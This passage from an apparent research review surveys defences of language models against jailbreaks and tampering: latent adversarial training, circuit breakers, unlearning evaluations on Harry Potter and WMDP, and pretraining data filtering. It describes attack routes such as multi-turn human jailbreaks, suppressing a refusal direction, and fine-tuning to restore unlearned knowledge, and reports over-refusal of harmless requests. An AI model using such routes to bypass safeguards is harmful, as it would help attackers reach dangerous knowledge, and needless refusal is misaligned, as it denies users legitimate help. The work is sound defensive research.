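Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text, and DeRTa trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer. People got past the fourth defence, Cygnet, on 70.4% of requests, but Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on it.

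They warn against directly comparing the human and automated attacks. Some of the automated attacks could use the model's weights, which the people couldn't, but all of them were limited to a single turn. More than 90% of the successful human jailbreaks took several turns. LAT trained the model on single requests, so the model may not have learned to resist attacks spread over long conversations.

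The experiment also didn't include an undefended Llama-3, so it doesn't measure how much LAT slowed people down. Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four. Several red teamers called it one of the hardest models they had worked on, while another found it only marginally harder to break than the normal Llama-3.

Some of them also complained that it refused harmless questions, especially after it had already refused a harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% compliance, but their test looked for stock refusal phrases in answers to single requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) used harmless requests chosen to tempt a model into refusing, and also counted indirect refusals. Llama-3-8B refused 28.5% of these requests after LAT, 39.5% after refusal training and 16.5% with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers did better than LAT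 both on this test and against human attackers. However, red teamers found that circuit breakers could reduce a conversation to gibberish, which a count of refusals may miss.

Several newer methods try to make LAT less computationally demanding or less likely to cause unnecessary refusals. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a calibration step and tests for unnecessary refusals as well as resistance to attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lightweight alternative to updating all of a model's weights.

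*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) makes a bigger change by training on examples that concern personality traits and don't mention harmful requests. It notes that LAT needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely damage a model's usefulness, and it reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a version in which the adversary pushes the model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, and training teaches the model to disagree. If the robustness result holds up, it would bring targeted LAT closer to the original aim of protecting against harms that nobody has listed.

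Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour, but said their results didn't confirm this. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in Llama-2-7B after untargeted LAT. They compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the difference lay along a few directions. LAT concentrated the difference in those directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal out. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after adversarial training on embeddings.

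This concentration could make refusal easier to switch off. When Abbas and colleagues suppressed each model's own main refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, but LAT clearly did worse than the embedding training. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models. Anyone who can download a model's weights can carry out this attack, but an ordinary user can't, so it falls outside the threat that Casper and colleagues set out to address.

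## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it, so that no jailbreak can bring it out. But it is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model that has lost a fact can give the same answers as one that only avoids stating it.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

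The MIT group began with the "Who's Harry Potter" model. Eldan and Russinovich had taken text about the books, replaced the details specific to Harry Potter's world with generic ones, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the result. They devised a score called Familiarity to measure the effect. The model continues short passages about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 checks each continuation for references that weren't already in the passage.

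Familiarity is the average score of a model's continuations. Each continuation earns 1 point if it contains a name or detail clearly unique to Harry Potter, 0.2 if it contains only something typical of the books' themes, such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. If 5 of 100 continuations contain a clear reference and 20 others contain only a thematic one, Familiarity is (5 + 0.2 × 20) / 100 = 0.09. The unlearned model's actual score was also 0.09, 77% below the original Llama-2's.

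Lynch and colleagues surveyed 17 earlier papers on unlearning and found that most tested little beyond whether the model had forgotten the target text and kept its general knowledge, and that none tried jailbreaks or other languages. The team then ran eight further tests on the Harry Potter model.

| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity stayed below the original model's |
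| Jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines of the first book, or a plot summary, in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the books | With 8,000, Familiarity came close to the original model's starting level |
| Trivia questions | Slightly better than the original on short answers, slightly worse on two-option questions |
| Probes of latent activations | As accurate as on the original for easy questions, a little less so for hard ones |
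| Comparison with a prompt telling the original model to feign ignorance | The prompt lowered the original's Familiarity, but not to the unlearned model's level |
| Side effects on related subjects | Familiarity fell in four of five domains |

The model passed the language test and the comparison with a simple prompt, but the other tests all exposed some weakness. The language result is weak evidence because the original Llama-2 also did badly in Spanish and Russian. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts an answer from a model's latent activations, succeeded on easy questions, which means the unlearned model still represented those answers internally. The side effects of unlearning included worse performance on English mythology and on the making of the Harry Potter films.

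The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the model may have learned some of the material from scratch from the 8,000 sentences, which make up about a tenth of the series. The team gave the original model the same fine-tuning, and it still outperformed the unlearned model, but they had no control model that had never been trained on the books.

Familiarity scores made the unlearning look more thorough than it was, because a high score requires the model to write words peculiar to Harry Potter, and Eldan and Russinovich's method trains it to avoid those words. A two-option trivia question requires only "A" or "B", and the near-equal trivia scores suggest that the model had mostly stopped writing about Harry Potter but still knew a good deal about him. Lynch and colleagues tested only this model, so their results don't show how well other unlearning methods would work.

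### Adding latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make unlearning more robust with targeted LAT. They first applied it to a modified version of the Harry Potter method. With a plot summary in the prompt, Familiarity was 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it, while the MMLU score fell from 0.456 to 0.439. They didn't repeat the trivia test, so this result depends on Familiarity, which had overstated how much the earlier model had unlearned.

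Their other experiments used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions published by Nathaniel Li and others in 2024. The questions cover biology and cybersecurity knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

The team added LAT to two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make that text less likely, and continues ordinary training on the retain set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations at one layer of the network and minimises this loss, averaged over the text:

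$$L = \|M_\theta(t_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M_\theta(t_r) - M_0(t_r)\|^2$$

Here *M*θ(*t*) is the activations that the model being trained produces for text *t*, and *M*₀(*t*) is those of the original model. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text *t*_f toward a fixed random vector *u*, scaled by *c*, which scrambles what the model would have computed. The second term, weighted by α, keeps activations on retain-set text *t*_r close to the original ones. With LAT, an adversary alters the activations just before this layer to make the forget-set text likely again, and training must still scramble this layer's activations.

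To test relearning, the team picked two examples from the forget set and trained each unlearned model on them up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's accuracy for models unlearned without LAT and 59.9% for those unlearned with it. Relearning raised the biology accuracy of the model unlearned by gradient ascent with LAT from 26.9% to 55.4%, compared with 62.5% for the original Zephyr-7B model. With gradient ascent alone, biology accuracy recovered completely. LAT's benefit for RMU is less certain. Biology accuracy after relearning was 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors over three runs were about 6 and 7 percentage points.

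Two documents, like Qi and colleagues' ten examples, can't supply that much knowledge, so most of it must have survived unlearning, with or without LAT.

### A larger test

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or latent activations. The team used each method to remove dual-use biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saving eight versions of the model per method during training. Adding one published model brought the total to 65 models.

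They scored each unlearned model *M′* against the original *M*:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W(\text{guessing})}$$

*W* is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. *U* measures general ability. The multiple-choice exams MMLU and AGIEval each make up a quarter of it, and MT-Bench makes up half. MT-Bench uses open-ended questions, so it also reflects fluency. A perfect result scores 1, and the original model scores 0.

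The score is the drop in WMDP accuracy minus the loss of general ability, divided by 0.45, the difference between the original model's accuracy of 0.70 and the 0.25 expected from guessing. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.59, so its score was (0.44 - 0.06) / 0.45, or 0.84. With LAT, WMDP accuracy fell by 0.38 and general ability by 0.05, so the score was 0.33 / 0.45, or 0.73.

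| Model | WMDP accuracy | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Adding LAT to RMU did not make it more resistant to tampering here. The best tampering attack closed about 70% of the gap to the original model for RMU alone and 84% for RMU with LAT, whereas LAT had helped in the 2024 results.

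Several differences between the studies could explain this. They used different base models. The 2024 attacker had two examples, while some 2025 attackers had 400, and the table gives the result of the most effective attack. LAT may slow relearning from very little data without stopping an attacker who has more. Tuning may also matter, since Sheshadri and colleagues chose the layers for LAT by experiment, whereas the 2025 paper lists the same settings for RMU with and without LAT.

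Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) later benchmarked twelve methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. Their findings support the 2025 result, as adding LAT to RMU gave no consistent gain in robustness. They argue that LAT protects a model only against changes close to those it trained on. They also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took many of their settings from Che and colleagues, so this isn't a fully independent check.

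TAR (tamper attack resistance), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, held up best against tampering. The model's accuracy never rose above 0.36. However, it scored only 0.12 on MT-Bench and could barely write fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value.

Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo every unlearning method that left the model useful, although the settings they list also include runs of 25 and 50 steps. Even a single update on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. This is strong evidence that the model still had the knowledge, since the attacker hadn't supplied it.

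Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test around this distinction. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. For every unlearning method that preserved general performance, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. This figure isn't adjusted for guessing, but it is far higher than guessing could produce. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, for example, guessing alone would count as 42% recovery.

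### Whether tampering predicts other failures

Che and colleagues also found some support for the assumption behind Casper's building analogy, that resistance to tampering predicts resistance to unfamiliar prompts. Three components explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked across the 65 models. They would explain much less if every attack exploited a separate weakness.

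The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The team also tried a prompt attack that its members from the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the others, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of how well the most effective prompt attack would do. Predictions based on four prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, compared with 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

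These results support using tampering as a cautious estimate of what prompts could do, but the estimate can be far higher than what prompts achieve. For circuit breakers, tampering raised accuracy to 0.66, while the best prompt reached 0.28. A company that keeps its weights private would learn from the tampering result that the knowledge is still in the model, but not whether any user could extract it. The 65 models all descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and most are snapshots from the same few training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

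The team ran similar experiments on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, including the LAT model from the jailbreak experiments. Attacks succeeded against all of them. The most effective were fine-tuning and Cascade, a proprietary attack from the company Haize Labs that uses several turns of conversation. The success of tampering attacks correlated with that of Cascade but not clearly with that of the standard prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to be conclusive.

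### Newer stress tests

Ordinary conversation can sometimes bring unlearned knowledge back. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models WMDP biology questions, then asked them to reconsider without indicating whether the first answer was right. One Llama model had been unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forget-set text as a rejected answer. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 47.8% after it was asked to reconsider.

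The RMU model stayed at about 27%, but Pan and Wang doubt that RMU erased the knowledge. When they told the model that an answer was wrong, it chose a different one only 17.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the original model. The figure may have held steady because the RMU model had become less responsive to instructions in general.

A multiple-choice test can also miss broader damage. In one example from Fan and colleagues, NPO and RMU both changed a model's correct choice to the same wrong one. When the models had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an incoherent sentence. Across the benchmark, methods like NPO scored close to RMU on multiple-choice questions in general subjects but did much worse at following instructions and solving written maths problems.

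*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) extended WMDP with jailbreaks and with "boundary" questions, which are safe but close in subject to the unlearned material. The boundary questions develop the side-effects test from the Harry Potter study. On Llama-3-8B, RMU lowered biology accuracy to 25.0%, and the best jailbreak raised it only to 28.1%. A simplified form of NPO lowered accuracy nearly as far, to 26.1%, but a jailbreak brought it back up to 60.1%.

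RMU's robustness came with large drops in accuracy, from 100% to 26% on the boundary questions and from 60% to 40% on MMLU. On Zephyr-7B, MMLU fell by only about one point, but boundary accuracy still dropped from 98% to 47%, so MMLU, the usual check on general knowledge, would have missed most of the harm. The boundary test is also limited, because it has only 100 questions per subject, GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity set but not the biology one.

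*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU and reports that a 3-billion-parameter model then recovered less of the unlearned knowledge under both harmful and harmless retraining.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The alternative to unlearning is to filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with the open research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

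Their filter first flagged documents with two or more terms from a list, then used a small language model to check whether each one was about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the model check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set, including many harmless ones.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word pieces) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. The defences added after training included circuit breakers with and without LAT, which performed about equally overall, although the LAT version tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

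Like unlearning, filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Circuit breakers helped against this, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The experiment also leaves open how well filtering would work on a much more capable model, since even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

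In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, review this and other evidence on models whose weights anyone can download. They conclude that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, or against very narrow topics, and one attempt to use it on OpenAI's gpt-oss model was ineffective. Cybersecurity is a particular problem because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, would need stricter filters.

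Developers also have to filter data before pretraining, so filtering can't repair an existing model without retraining it. Casper and colleagues don't expect any method to protect open models permanently. Someone with enough data can fine-tune the safeguards away, and developers can only make that harder.
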